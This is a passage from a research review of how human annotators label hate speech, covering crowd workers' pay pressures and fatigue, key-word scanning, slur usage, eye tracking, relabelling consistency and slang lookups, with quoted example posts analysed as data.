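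Researchers may add their own default when they count the votes. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) describes an Amharic dataset with five labels per tweet. When two labels had two votes each, the team gave priority to "hate", then to "offensive". A tweet with two votes for "hate", two for "normal" and one for "offensive" was therefore labeled hate speech, although three of its five annotators had chosen another label.

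### Pay and the fear of rejected work

All nine workers used Mechanical Turk mainly for the money. Requesters can refuse to pay for answers they dislike, and each rejection lowers the worker's approval rate, which many requesters check before they let anyone start a task. P-9 therefore avoided giving his own opinion, saying "being subjective is a big no-no for me on MTurk". P-4 didn't want to spoil anyone's dataset and believed that requesters "are not looking for my opinion". P-8 said she didn't always agree with the rules on hate speech, "but uh, you follow the rules".

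A worker in this position has to judge both whether a borderline tweet is hateful and which label the requester will accept. Suppose a worker recognises a reclaimed slur but expects most other workers to flag the tweet. If the requester might reject answers that differ from the majority, flagging it is safer. The annotators would then seem to agree more than they do. The interviews don't show how often this happens, but several workers described the pressure that could cause it.

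Detailed instructions reduce the risk because they tell workers what the requester wants. P-1 said that if a task only told him to annotate hate speech, he would ask himself what he thought hate speech was, but if it gave a definition, he would use that. His answer matches the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive tasks. P-4 felt "uncomfortable" with the brief instructions in the first part of the task because requesters had previously rejected her work after giving her too little guidance.

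Some workers still put their own values first. P-6 thought his long record on the platform gave him "a bit of power in the system", and he left tasks that conflicted with his values. If others do the same, the people who finish a hate speech task will tend to be those who can accept its rules. P-8 said that she followed the rules, but also that she sometimes stood by her own view and got into trouble for it. She may have been describing different kinds of task.

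Pay also affects how long workers think. Most requesters pay by the task, so a worker who spends twice as long on a difficult tweet earns half as much per hour. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that workers may skim or skip long instructions for this reason. P-4 found that the extra detail in the second part of the task took more thought.

Requesters can't solve this just by setting a minimum time. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 42% of workers said they did other things until the minimum time was up, and 22% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. One respondent said that very high pay can backfire too, because everyone rushes to complete as many tasks as possible before the batch runs out.

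About a fifth of respondents said they gave untruthful answers to questions about offensive content. This is worrying for hate speech datasets, but because the survey grouped such questions with personal ones about matters like age and mental health, it doesn't measure how many workers would enter a label they believed to be false.

### Mood and fatigue

P-3 said that his mood could change his answers. On a day when he was thinking "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today", he might choose "not hate speech". The same person could therefore label the same borderline tweet differently on different days, even with the same instructions.

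P-4 said she could keep going in other tasks, but when labelling hate speech she had to leave her computer every 30 minutes or so, even if she felt emotionally detached from it. In the study by Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, one annotator found the work "disillusioning and demoralizing" at times, while another reported no major or lasting effect and would have liked more compassionate comments in the mix.

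Direct accounts like these are scarce. Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024), in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, wanted to interview annotators about how hate speech affects their health, but they had no ethics approval, so they relied on earlier literature. They conclude that prolonged exposure harms annotators. Much of the research they draw on concerns content moderators, who may spend whole working days viewing violent images as well as text.

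*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on whether tiredness changes labels. It uses labels from 908 workers on Prolific, another crowd work platform. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets, in random order, for hate speech and offensive language. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely to be labelled "hate speech" than the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language".

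Boredom or fatigue could explain the decline, since a tired worker may stop looking for hostile meanings and answer "no" because it is easier. Workers might instead have become less sensitive after reading many offensive tweets. Nobody measured how tired the workers were. Everyone who received a batch also saw its tweets in the same order, so Beck and colleagues couldn't compare labels for the same tweet early and late in a session. The effect is small, but many annotators label far more than 50 posts at a time.

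### What 109 workers did with 140 tweets

The companion experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues shows how workers labelled tweets when no interviewer was watching. Two of the researchers first labelled 14,000 tweets, and an expert on discrimination and free speech law reviewed the labels and settled conflicts. The researchers kept the 50 tweets found to be hateful and added 90 others at random. They used the expert labels as the gold standard but acknowledged that these aren't the final truth about what counts as hate speech.

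In the first phase, each worker labelled 15 tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". In the second, the same worker labelled 15 different tweets as "not hate speech" or one of five kinds of hate speech: threats and violent abuse, sexualised abuse, other objectifying speech, other contemptuous speech, and other hate speech. In the table, "hateful" covers all five kinds. The percentages come from the paper's counts, which include 14 judgments per worker in each phase, probably because the fifteenth item was an attention check.

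| Measure | Two options | Six options |
|---|---|---|
| Judged hateful, among tweets the experts called hateful | 279 of 556 (50%) | 401 of 535 (75%) |
| Judged hateful, among the other tweets | 268 of 970 (28%) | 495 of 991 (50%) |
| Judgments that matched the experts | 64% | 59% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, hateful or not | 0.149 | 0.161 |
| Average time per tweet | 14.3 seconds | 15.2 seconds |

With two options, the workers missed half of the hate speech that the experts had found. Even for the four tweets that the experts classed as threats or violent abuse, workers chose "not hate speech" in 25 of 47 judgments. This is surprising because, in the interviews, P-3 and P-4 treated threats or calls to violence as the clearest sign of hate speech. Some workers may not have recognised the threats, and others may have thought that a threat against one woman wasn't an attack on women as a group.

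In the second phase, workers flagged a larger share of the tweets that experts considered hateful, which the paper presents as a sign that clear instructions and examples help. But they also flagged many more of the tweets that experts considered harmless, so their overall agreement with the experts fell. Workers had become much more willing to call a tweet hateful but only slightly better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones, as the gap between the rates at which they flagged the two rose only from 23 percentage points to 25.

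The list of options may have encouraged this. Five of the six answers were kinds of hate speech, and "other hate speech" covered anything workers thought "ought to be tagged as hate speech", which invites a personal opinion. Among the tweets the experts called harmless, the most common false label was "other contemptuous speech", with 151 of the 495. A worker who, like P-3, wanted a label milder than plain "hate speech" may have seen that label as the middle option.

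Careless clicking would also produce more hateful labels in the second phase. Someone who clicked at random would call 50% of tweets hateful with two options and 83% with six. But a constant rate of random clicking can't explain the whole rise, because about two thirds of all judgments would have to be random. Those judgments alone would have led workers to flag a third of the harmless tweets in the first phase, and they flagged 28%.

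Everyone used the two options first and saw different tweets in the second phase, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the extra categories. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since Beck and colleagues found that workers gave fewer hate labels later in a session. But practice on the first 15 tweets, the longer instructions or a growing suspicion that the researchers wanted workers to find hate could each have affected the labels.

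*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), the source of the data that Beck and colleagues analysed, showed in a controlled experiment that the layout of a task can change labels on its own. It assigned workers to five layouts for labelling hate speech and offensive language. At the start of a batch, workers labelled about 28% of tweets as hate speech when one screen offered "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither", and about 35% when they went through the whole batch for offensive language first and then again for hate speech. This 7-point difference is much smaller than the rise of more than 20 points between the two phases of the Mechanical Turk study, but the two studies' layouts also differed in other ways.

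Workers' labels also varied with their politics and gender. In the first phase, left-leaning workers called 29% of tweets hateful and right-leaning workers 42%. In the second, the figures were 45% and 68%. This is the reverse of what one would expect if right-leaning Americans put free speech first. Women also flagged more tweets than men in the first phase (42% against 31%), but the difference wasn't significant in the second.

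Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection, tended to flag more tweets and to agree less with the experts. This fits P-6's cautious default, since someone who sees women as vulnerable may think it worse to miss an attack on them than to flag a harmless tweet. Carelessness might also explain part of the pattern, because random clicking would flag at least half of the tweets, and the experts considered only about a third hateful.

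Both studies used workers from one platform and tweets sent to only seven public figures. All the hate speech was sexist or misogynistic, so the workers already knew which kind of target to look for. Workers may have different doubts about posts on migrants or religious groups, and may need other ways to deal with them.

### Asking a chatbot

None of the nine workers is quoted as using a chatbot. A worker today could paste a borderline post into one and ask what a word means, which resembles looking the word up on Urban Dictionary. The worker could also ask which label to choose, but then the dataset would record the chatbot's judgment as a person's.

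In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used language models to summarise texts. This early estimate suggested that chatbots might take over much crowd work, but they save much less effort on a yes-or-no label that takes 14 seconds than on a summary.

More recent evidence suggests that AI use is far lower across crowd work as a whole. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% had used ChatGPT to help answer a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved such help. The share of AI-assisted submissions didn't rise detectably over the three years.

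The 1% figure includes only cases in which ChatGPT contributed to an answer, so it probably leaves out workers who only asked what a slang word meant. But workers sent ChatGPT messages of any kind during only 1.8% of submissions, so asking it about slang must also have been rare. They may have asked other chatbots, which about three quarters of them used more than once a month, but the researchers didn't collect those histories. The study also has no separate figure for hate speech tasks.

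Although average use of ChatGPT was low, it could still badly affect a small project that happened to recruit one of the heaviest users. Just 21 workers, about 5% of the total, accounted for 64% of the submissions made with its help. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed kinds of answer, as hate speech labeling does, but Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers. Workers also had little to fear from requesters, who approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 cases where the instructions had prohibited AI and a payment decision had been made, and requesters had paid for all of them.

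Some researchers openly give annotators a language model's suggestions. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), nine annotators worked on social media posts about vaccination with suggested labels and explanations. All nine found these extremely helpful and reported over 60% less exhaustion than without explanations. That would help someone like P-4, who had to take a break every half hour. But annotators can find a suggestion helpful because it ends their doubt, whether or not it is right. A model that sees only the post also lacks the same context they do.

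## Scanning for key words and rereading

Two of the habits the crowd workers described, looking for key words and rereading, amount to reading a post twice. The annotator first notices a word, then goes back to see how the sender used it.

Coders should have reread one tweet in the dataset by Davidson and colleagues, which they labelled hate speech although its writer was objecting to a slur. The tweet reads "Why no boycott of racist 'redskins'?" and ends with the hashtag #ChangeTheName. The researchers suspect that the coders skimmed it and picked out the offensive word.

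Scanning a post for key words is quick but unreliable, especially in datasets that researchers built by searching for slurs. Rereading can correct a mistake, but only when the post contains the clue that the annotator missed.

### How much a key word is worth as evidence

A word is evidence that a post is hateful only if it is more common in hateful posts than in others. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common:

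likelihood ratio = P(word | hateful) / P(word | not hateful)

Multiplying the odds that a post is hateful by a word's likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the word. In an invented set of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful, so the odds are 1 to 9. A certain slur appears in 60 of the hateful posts (60%) and 54 of the other 900 (6%), so its likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.06, or 10. The odds that a post with the slur is hateful are therefore 10 to 9, a probability of 53%.

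If researchers search for the slur and keep only the 114 posts that contain it, both probabilities in the ratio become 1. The ratio is then 1, and the slur can't help an annotator tell one post from another. As before, 60 of the 114 posts (53%) are hateful. But an annotator who has noticed that about half the posts in the task are hateful, and then grows more suspicious of one because it contains the slur, counts the same evidence twice. Applying a ratio of 10 would wrongly raise the annotator's estimate from 53% to 92%.

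The dataset by Davidson and colleagues comes close to this case. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, checked it and two others against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. The third, AbuseEval, has expert labels for abuse rather than hate speech. These ratios follow from their counts:

| Dataset | How its makers found the posts | Hateful or abusive posts with a listed word | Other posts with a listed word | Likelihood ratio |
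|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Searched for slurs | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.99 |
| Founta and colleagues | Random sample, topped up with negative tweets containing listed words | 53.8% | 30.8% | 1.75 |
| AbuseEval | Mostly searched for phrases such as "you are" and "gun control" | 26.1% | 11.5% | 2.26 |

In the first dataset, a listed word is no evidence of hate speech. In the second it is weak evidence, because the "other posts" include offensive ones, and 87% of those contain a listed word. Against normal posts and spam alone, the ratio is 6.6. Against offensive posts alone it is 0.62, so a listed word is evidence that a post is offensive rather than hateful. Scanning for rude words works fairly well for finding rude posts, but it didn't help these annotators much in telling hateful posts from offensive ones.

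The ratios are averages over long, crude lists of words. The list that Davidson and colleagues searched with includes "Charlie" and "bird", which most people who tweet them don't use as slurs. Particular words can be much better evidence of hate speech than the list as a whole. The same team found that the n-word spelled with "-er" appeared mostly in tweets labelled hate speech, while the spelling with "-a" appeared in both hateful tweets and ones that were only offensive. An annotator who knows which words to look for will therefore do better than you would expect from a ratio of 0.99.

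The chance that a post containing a key word is hateful also depends on how common hate speech is. For *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), trained annotators labeled 240,000 random tweets from one day. On average, 0.7% were hateful, and Tonneau's later one-day study found even less. At 0.7%, even a word with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the chance that a post is hateful to only 6.6%, so most posts with that word on an ordinary timeline would still not be hateful.

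There is some evidence that annotators give words too much weight. Davidson and colleagues told their coders that an offensive word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech, but the coders still labeled a tweet that used the b-word about curiosity as hate speech, perhaps because they took curiosity for a person. The team also cites earlier work on anti-Black tweets, in which 86% of the tweets labeled "racist" got that label because they contained offensive words.

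Yin and Zubiaga conclude that crowd workers rely on key words more than experts do, and that good instructions reduce this. They point to friendly uses of the n-word, which Davidson and colleagues' workers consistently labelled "offensive", while some in Founta and colleagues' dataset were labelled "hateful". The comparison is weak because the datasets differ in their posts and definitions as well as their annotators. Rude words would also be associated with the label "offensive" even if every annotator had read every tweet carefully.

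### What people use slurs for

In *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) sorted 39,811 Reddit comments by how the writer used a slur. Each comment contained the n-word, the f-word or one slur for transgender people. They trained 20 annotators over two days, had two of them label each comment, and settled disagreements themselves.

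| Use of the slur | Comments | Share | Pairs of annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 51.6% | 9% |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed | 16,729 | 42.0% | 35% |
| Another word with the same spelling | 1,998 | 5.0% | 32% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 1.4% | 68% |

The second row covers counter-speech, quotations, discussion of the word, sarcasm and memories of being called it. Nearly all the comments in the third row contain the t-slur, which car enthusiasts use to mean a transmission and skateboarders use to mean a curved ramp.

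An annotator who treated every slur as derogatory would be wrong about almost half of these comments. Kurrek and colleagues deliberately drew on communities that support the targeted groups as well as on hostile and general ones, so that share doesn't describe Reddit as a whole. About 59% of the comments with the f-word or the t-slur were derogatory, but only 38% of those with the n-word were. "Derogatory" is also broader than hate speech, since it includes comments in which people use a slur to insult themselves.

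The last column is more informative about borderline posts. Annotators rarely disagreed about comments that ended up as derogatory, but they disagreed about a third of the quotations, discussions and similar uses, and about two thirds of the reclaimed ones. The first pass is enough for a plain insult, but labelling gets harder when the annotator has to work out whether the word is being used in another way.

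### Hateful posts with no marked word

An annotator who scans for slurs will miss hateful posts that contain none. The guidelines for HateInsights, a dataset of Urdu posts, include an example of hate speech that uses only ordinary words to say that Afghans should not be allowed to hold office.

Estimates of how common such posts are vary widely, even for the same dataset. Yin and Zubiaga found that 46% of the hateful tweets in the dataset by Founta and colleagues contain no listed word. Rahman and colleagues took their words from the same two websites, but their figures for that dataset imply only about 9%. The two teams probably matched words to tweets differently or used different versions of the lists. In AbuseEval, 74% of abusive tweets contain no listed word.

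Collecting posts by searching for slurs hides the problem, because the search misses hateful posts that contain none. In the dataset by Davidson and colleagues, only 22 of the 1,430 hateful tweets lack a listed word. Rahman and colleagues instead took a random sample of tweets, scored it with several classifiers, and drew their posts from those that any classifier rated as likely enough to be hateful. About 13% of the hateful tweets they found have no listed word. The true share is probably higher, because they had trained the classifiers on older datasets, most of which were collected by searching for such words.

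Some of the tweets that a key-word scan misses are also borderline because they count as hate speech only under a broad definition. One example of hate without hate words from Rahman and colleagues is a tweet joking that anyone who controls all three branches of government and still gets nothing done must be a Republican. Many people would call that ordinary political mockery.

People catch some hate speech that contains no slur. Davidson and colleagues' coders correctly labelled a tweet saying that anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States, though the classifier missed it. But the coders overlooked another tweet, which said that white people need weapons against "subhuman trash", and the classifier labelled that one correctly.

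HateXplain, whose annotators had seen several examples of each label, may contain many such misses. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 test posts where a classifier disagreed with the gold label. They judged the gold label doubtful for 335 of them, or 17% of the whole test set. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about an identity group. Because the researchers reviewed only disagreements, they could not have found errors that the classifier and the annotators shared.

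### The words annotators highlight

Some projects ask annotators to mark the words that justify a label. In *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers highlighted an average of 5.5 words in hateful posts, while posts across the dataset averaged 23.4 words. *Understanding hate speech* (Arshad and Shahzad, 2024), which presents HateInsights, reports about seven highlighted words in hateful posts and an average post length of 35.8 words. Annotators in both projects marked roughly a fifth of a typical post, though the true share in HateInsights is probably somewhat lower because its hateful posts are longer than average.

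In HateXplain, the three content words that annotators highlighted most often in hateful posts were two slurs and "moslems", and 30% of those posts contain at least one of them. This fits the idea that annotators decide based on a few words, and "moslems" suggests that they look for a target as well as an insult. But Mathew and colleagues had collected the posts with a list of hateful words, so such words were bound to be common.

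Highlights are also a poor record of how annotators reached their decisions. In both projects, annotators highlighted words only after a majority had labelled the post "hateful" or "offensive". Mathew and colleagues could not always get the person who had labelled a post to highlight it, so some annotators were justifying labels that others had chosen. People asked for evidence will mark something, and single words are easier to mark than a tone or an implication.

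Annotators don't always point to the same evidence, either. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the highlights in HateXplain and 0.42 for its labels. In a Portuguese dataset labelled by two experts, alpha was 0.62 for highlights and 0.75 for labels. People who choose the same label may therefore be responding to partly different words, and a majority vote on the label conceals that. HateInsights lacks the clearest examples of this because Arshad and Shahzad dropped the few posts where the annotators' highlights didn't overlap at all.

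### Where annotators look

Eye tracking records how people read before they are asked to give reasons. In *Eyes Don't Lie*, Alaçam, Hoeken and Zarrieß (2024) recorded the eye movements of 43 German university students reading 90 German sentences, most of them about women, and named the dataset GAZE4HATE.

Sixty of the sentences came in sets of three that differ by a word or two. "Women belong in the kitchen" is hateful, "Pots belong in the kitchen" is neutral, and "Women belong in the government" is positive. The other 30 included harsh remarks about men. Each student read a sentence while a camera tracked their eyes, then pressed a key. They then rated the sentence from 1 (very positive) to 7 (extremely hateful), said how confident they were, and clicked on the words that contributed to the rating. Ratings of 5 or more counted as hate.

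When someone reads a line of text, their eyes rest on one spot, jump to the next, and sometimes jump back. Each rest is called a fixation. The table compares sentences that a student rated hateful with those the same or another student rated neutral or positive. F measures the difference between the two groups relative to the variation within them, and chance alone would give a value near 1.

| Measure | What it records for a word | F, all words | F, clicked words |
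|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Share of the reading time spent on it | 44.3 | 24.5 |
| Fixation count | Share of all fixations that fall on it | 50.0 | 28.5 |
| First-run fixations | Fixations during the eye's first visit | 54.2 | 11.5 |
| Average pupil size | How wide the pupil is while looking at it | 32.8 | 19.1 |
| Run count | How often the eye enters and leaves it | 0.1 (not significant) | 6.9 |
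| Returns to the word | Jumps back to it from later words | 2.1 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Returns from the word | Jumps from it back to earlier words | 0.6 (not significant) | 0.6 (not significant) |

Dwell time and fixation count both differed clearly between hateful and other sentences, but these are hardly separate findings. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the two measures in another experiment. It also notes that dwell time includes both the first visit and any rereading. In GAZE4HATE, the first visit differed strongly but return visits didn't, so the difference in dwell time probably arose mostly on the first visit.

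The returns are the closest measure of rereading here, and they were not related to hatefulness. The students may have gone back equally often in hateful and harmless sentences. That would make sense if people reread when they are unsure, because they can be unsure about either kind of sentence. Testing this would require comparing sentences that readers found easy with sentences they found hard. The only sign of rereading is the run count for the clicked words, and that effect is small.

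The link between eye movements and ratings is also weak, even where it is statistically clear. There were about 3,600 usable ratings. If each contributed at least one measurement, an F of 54 means that the rating accounts for at most about 1.5% of the variation in that eye-movement measure. One student's eye movements would therefore be a poor guide to how they would rate the sentence.

Alaçam and colleagues also added eye-movement data to four classifiers that predicted each student's ratings. The best single measure raised the macro F1 score from 0.63 to 0.69 for one classifier, and by 0.02 or 0.03 for the others. For one of the four, the most helpful measure was returns from a word, which hadn't differed between hateful and other sentences. Some of these gains may be luck, because each is the best result from about a dozen measures.

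Eye movements can't show what a reader was thinking. A long look at a word may mean that the word is rare, long, unexpected or disgusting, but it doesn't show whether the reader took the sentence as a joke or a quotation. Alacam, Hoeken and Zarrieß, in *Gaze Signals For Hate Speech Evaluation*, divide the task into understanding a sentence and then deciding about it. The experiment recorded eye movements only up to the key press, so much of the deciding may have happened afterwards. The instructions also told students to read as quickly as possible, and no sentence was longer than 14 words. This set-up would hardly capture the behaviour of a crowd worker who returns to a puzzling tweet three times.

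The ratings may be better evidence that key words influenced the students. "Minions can do nothing and are too stupid" was meant to be neutral, since minions are cartoon characters, but on average the students rated it hateful. Their instructions defined hate speech only as expressing a very negative stance, so this rating didn't break the rules. The students seem to have reacted to the word "stupid" regardless of whether the sentence insulted a real person.

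The clicks support a similar caution about highlights, because a marked word mattered to the reader but need not be hostile. Students clicked on about a third of the words in hateful sentences and about as many in positive ones. In "Women belong in the kitchen", where no word is hateful by itself, they picked "women".

### The same post, weeks later

If careful reading settled what a post means, an annotator who reread it later should give it the same label. Rahman and colleagues argue that this is a fairer test than agreement with other people when a question is partly a matter of opinion. People can have different favourite ice cream flavours, for example, but each person should name the same one when asked again. In the researchers' own project, annotators' final verdicts matched their answers to earlier questions about the same tweet 94.5% of the time, though they gave both in one sitting,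 with the earlier answers fresh in mind.

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) paid German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 short texts as hateful or not, half in each language. After a longer gap of two to eight weeks, the same people labelled the same texts again, half of them now in the other language. The results cover the 22 people who finished both rounds and passed all the attention checks.

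When annotators labelled a text again, they gave it the same label 74.5% of the time on average, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Consistency was no lower for texts that had changed language (76.9%) than for those that hadn't (72.3%). It also didn't fall further as the gap grew beyond two weeks, although this finding is based on few people.

The most consistent person repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent only 20%. Someone guessing at random would repeat about half. The order of the two answers varied, so the least consistent person may have confused them in one round. Without this person, the average would be about 77%.

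Two quite different situations could produce a figure of 74.5%. If an annotator has the same probability p of choosing the less likely label for every text, the chance of giving the same label twice is:

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.745 when p is 0.15, so each text would have a 15% chance of getting the annotator's less usual label on any given day. Alternatively, the annotator might always give the same label to about 49% of the texts and toss a coin for the other 51%, since 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 is also 0.745. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The texts that people relabelled inconsistently tended to be those that different people disagreed about (a correlation of 0.62), so the inconsistency was concentrated in some texts.

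Abercrombie and colleagues use the two kinds of agreement to sort texts. If annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier labels, the text is straightforward. If each annotator is consistent but they disagree with each other, it is a matter of opinion. If annotators don't agree with their own earlier labels, the text is ambiguous or difficult. This test is more useful for a borderline post than a split vote, which can't separate the last two cases, but it requires everyone to label the texts twice.

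It also changes how to interpret disagreement between annotators. Two different people gave different labels 35.8% of the time, and one person gave different labels on two occasions 25.5% of the time. If each person has a fixed leaning on each text and their two answers are independent draws from it, inconsistency accounts for 25.5 of the 35.8 percentage points, and lasting differences between people account for the other 10.3. The mix-up exaggerates this somewhat. Still, a good part of what researchers attribute to subjectivity, as the linguist working with Sandri and colleagues often did, may come from people who would have answered differently on another day.

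Taking a majority vote removes some of this inconsistency. The majority label of all 22 people stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts. Most datasets have only three to five votes per post, so their borderline labels are probably less stable. Annotators don't always waver this much. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a project in which closely supervised experts labelled abuse with a kappa of 0.89 between their first and second rounds.

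The annotators in this experiment reread each text later, with no new information, and changed about a quarter of their labels. Nothing in the results suggests that the second labels were better than the first, which is discouraging for workers who reread doubtful posts.

### What a second reading can recover

Rereading does help when the annotator has missed something that is in the post. Tonneau and colleagues looked at neutral tweets that classifiers had wrongly scored as hateful, and a person who was skimming could make the same mistakes:

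- One tweet asks whether it was "the political scientist" who called Ukrainians "subhumans". On a second look, the annotator can see that the writer is asking about someone else's words.
- Another says that "emigration is a catastrophy". A hurried reader may take it for "immigration", and rereading corrects that.
- A third reads "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", after a user name. The annotator can read it ten times without finding out who "they" are or what they say.

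Researchers can also build the second pass into the task. Rahman and colleagues had annotators look for derogatory or violent language, then for the group it was aimed at, and highlight both before labeling the tweet. This makes it harder to label it hateful because of one rude word. Agreement was still low, and the extra steps can't help when the text doesn't identify the target.

Kurrek and colleagues took 100 comments that their annotators had labelled derogatory, from a forum where transgender people parody discussions of transgender topics, and relabelled them with the full thread and the user's history in view. Forty-four of the labels changed. A forum devoted to satire is an extreme case, and the results of Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that some labels would change on any second attempt. But for one comment, a line in capitals about being stuck in "[t-slur] reality", the user's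 history showed that the writer was transgender, which annotators could not have learned by rereading the comment.

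## Looking up slang and coded words

Rereading doesn't help when an annotator doesn't know a word. One of the nine crowd workers looked up unfamiliar words on sites like Urban Dictionary. A lookup often shows what a word can mean, but not what a particular writer meant by it, and a coded word may not be listed. People who know the community can fill some of these gaps, but they are harder to find than a dictionary, and they also disagree.

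### One lookup, step by step

Take the invented post "Her whole family is ratchet." An annotator who knows a ratchet only as a tool might go through these steps:

1. They notice that the post makes no sense, since a family can't be a tool.
2. They look the word up and find three senses: a mechanism that turns in one direction only, a verb for raising something step by step, and a slang insult, often aimed at women, for someone coarse or badly behaved.
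3. They rule out the first two, because the sentence needs an adjective.
4. They put the third sense back into the post, and it fits.

After looking up the term, the annotator understands the sentence but still doesn't know how to label it. The writer could be sneering at a Black family, complaining about a neighbour's parties or teasing a cousin, and the dictionary entry is the same in all three cases. Annotators also won't look up a word like "snowflake" or "skypes" if they think they already know it.

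In *Hateful Word in Context Classification*, Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam (2024) showed annotators each term in a sentence, along with the definition that applied there, so nobody had to look it up or choose between senses. The 4,029 sentences were examples from Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, for terms with at least one offensive or derogatory sense. Three crowd workers rated the term's meaning in each sentence as not hateful, weakly hateful or strongly hateful, or said they couldn't decide. The dataset is called HateWiC, where WiC stands for "word in context".

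Even with the right definition on the screen, all three workers agreed on only 60% of the sentences when the researchers merged the two hateful ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, no higher than in many studies that gave annotators no definitions of words. The instructions asked for personal judgments, which probably lowered agreement.

Wiktionary defines "carrot cruncher" as "Someone from a rural background." In one sentence, the writer claims to be stylish "even though I've turned into a carrot cruncher", and all three workers rated the term not hateful. In another, the writer swears at someone and calls them a carrot cruncher, and all three rated it strongly hateful. Of the 1,888 definitions in the dataset, 319 (17%) had at least one sentence that most workers rated hateful and one that most rated not hateful. The true share may well be higher, because the dataset has only about two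 sentences per definition, and a definition with one sentence can't have both. But a majority among only three workers is unstable, so some of the 319 are probably due to chance.

### Why people differ over the same word

In a follow-up, *Not Just Who or What*, Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predict when an annotator will disagree with the majority. They measured the association between each feature and disagreement with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

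| Feature | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| Which annotator gave the label | 0.14 |
| What the word says about a person, such as ethnicity or profession | 0.07 |
| The annotator's ethnicity | 0.07 |
| Length of the sentence | 0.06 |
| The annotator's age | 0.04 |
| The annotator's gender | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Annotator combined with what the word says about a person | 0.29 |

Each feature has only a weak effect on its own. Knowing an annotator's age, gender or ethnicity reveals less about their labels than knowing which individual they are. The researchers conclude from the last row that disagreement depends on who is interpreting what. For example, an annotator might be quick to see hate in words about ethnicity but not in words about jobs.

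That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the figure of 0.29 suggests. V tends to rise with the number of groups compared, even if the groups don't really differ. Combining 48 annotators with 13 kinds of word gives up to 624 groups. With about 12,000 labels, chance would produce a V of around √(623/12,000), or 0.23. For the 48 annotators alone, the chance value is about 0.06.

Some disagreements may just be mistakes. One annotator labelled the word "napoleon" hateful in a sentence where a woman "attacked her napoleon". The researchers suggest that the sentence was too short to make the sense clear, but the definition beside it was for a pastry.

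### Urban Dictionary as a source

Annotators outside such experiments have to find the definition themselves. Anyone can write an entry for Urban Dictionary, which has few rules about what makes a good definition. Visitors vote entries up or down, and the site shows the most popular definition of a word first.

Nguyen, McGillivray and Yasseri (2017), in *Emo, Love, and God*, analysed a complete copy of Urban Dictionary from July 2016. It held about 2.7 million entries for 1.6 million words and phrases. Most words had only one entry, and most contributors had written only one.

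Urban Dictionary records new slang quickly. Its first entry for "selfie" dates from 2009, four years before Oxford's online dictionary added the word. To measure coverage, the researchers combined the words in Urban Dictionary and Wiktionary, ignoring capitalization. About 70% of the combined list appeared only in Urban Dictionary, 25% only in Wiktionary and 5% in both. But many of the words found only in Urban Dictionary may be one person's invention. When the researchers counted only Urban Dictionary words with at least two entries, 20% of the combined list appeared only in Urban Dictionary and 73% only in Wiktionary. An annotator therefore has more reason to trust a meaning that several people have described independently.

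The votes are a weak guide to quality. Entries with many up votes also tend to have many down votes, which suggests that the totals mostly reflect how many people saw the entry. The researchers also had crowd workers judge a sample of entries, including the two highest-ranked definitions of each word and a random one. With names and mere opinions excluded, the workers already knew the meaning given in 20% of the top definitions and 14% of the random ones.

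People use slang dictionaries to look up unfamiliar meanings, so the low figures aren't a fault in themselves. But an annotator who doesn't know a meaning can't easily tell whether anyone uses it. One entry defines "coffee" as "a person who is coughed upon", which is clearly a joke, but a made-up insult would be harder to spot.

Some offensive entries define an offensive word in neutral terms, while others attach an insult to an ordinary word, such as a definition of women as "The root of all evil". An annotator who finds the second kind might also conclude that the word itself is a known insult. Workers ranked three definitions of the same word from 1 (least offensive) to 3 (most offensive). The top definitions averaged 1.95 and the random ones 2.11, so voting pushes offensive entries down only slightly.

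These figures are ten years old, and the site's content may have changed. But the open entry policy explains both the site's speed and its unreliability, so annotators would do well to check surprising definitions elsewhere.

### Lists of hateful words

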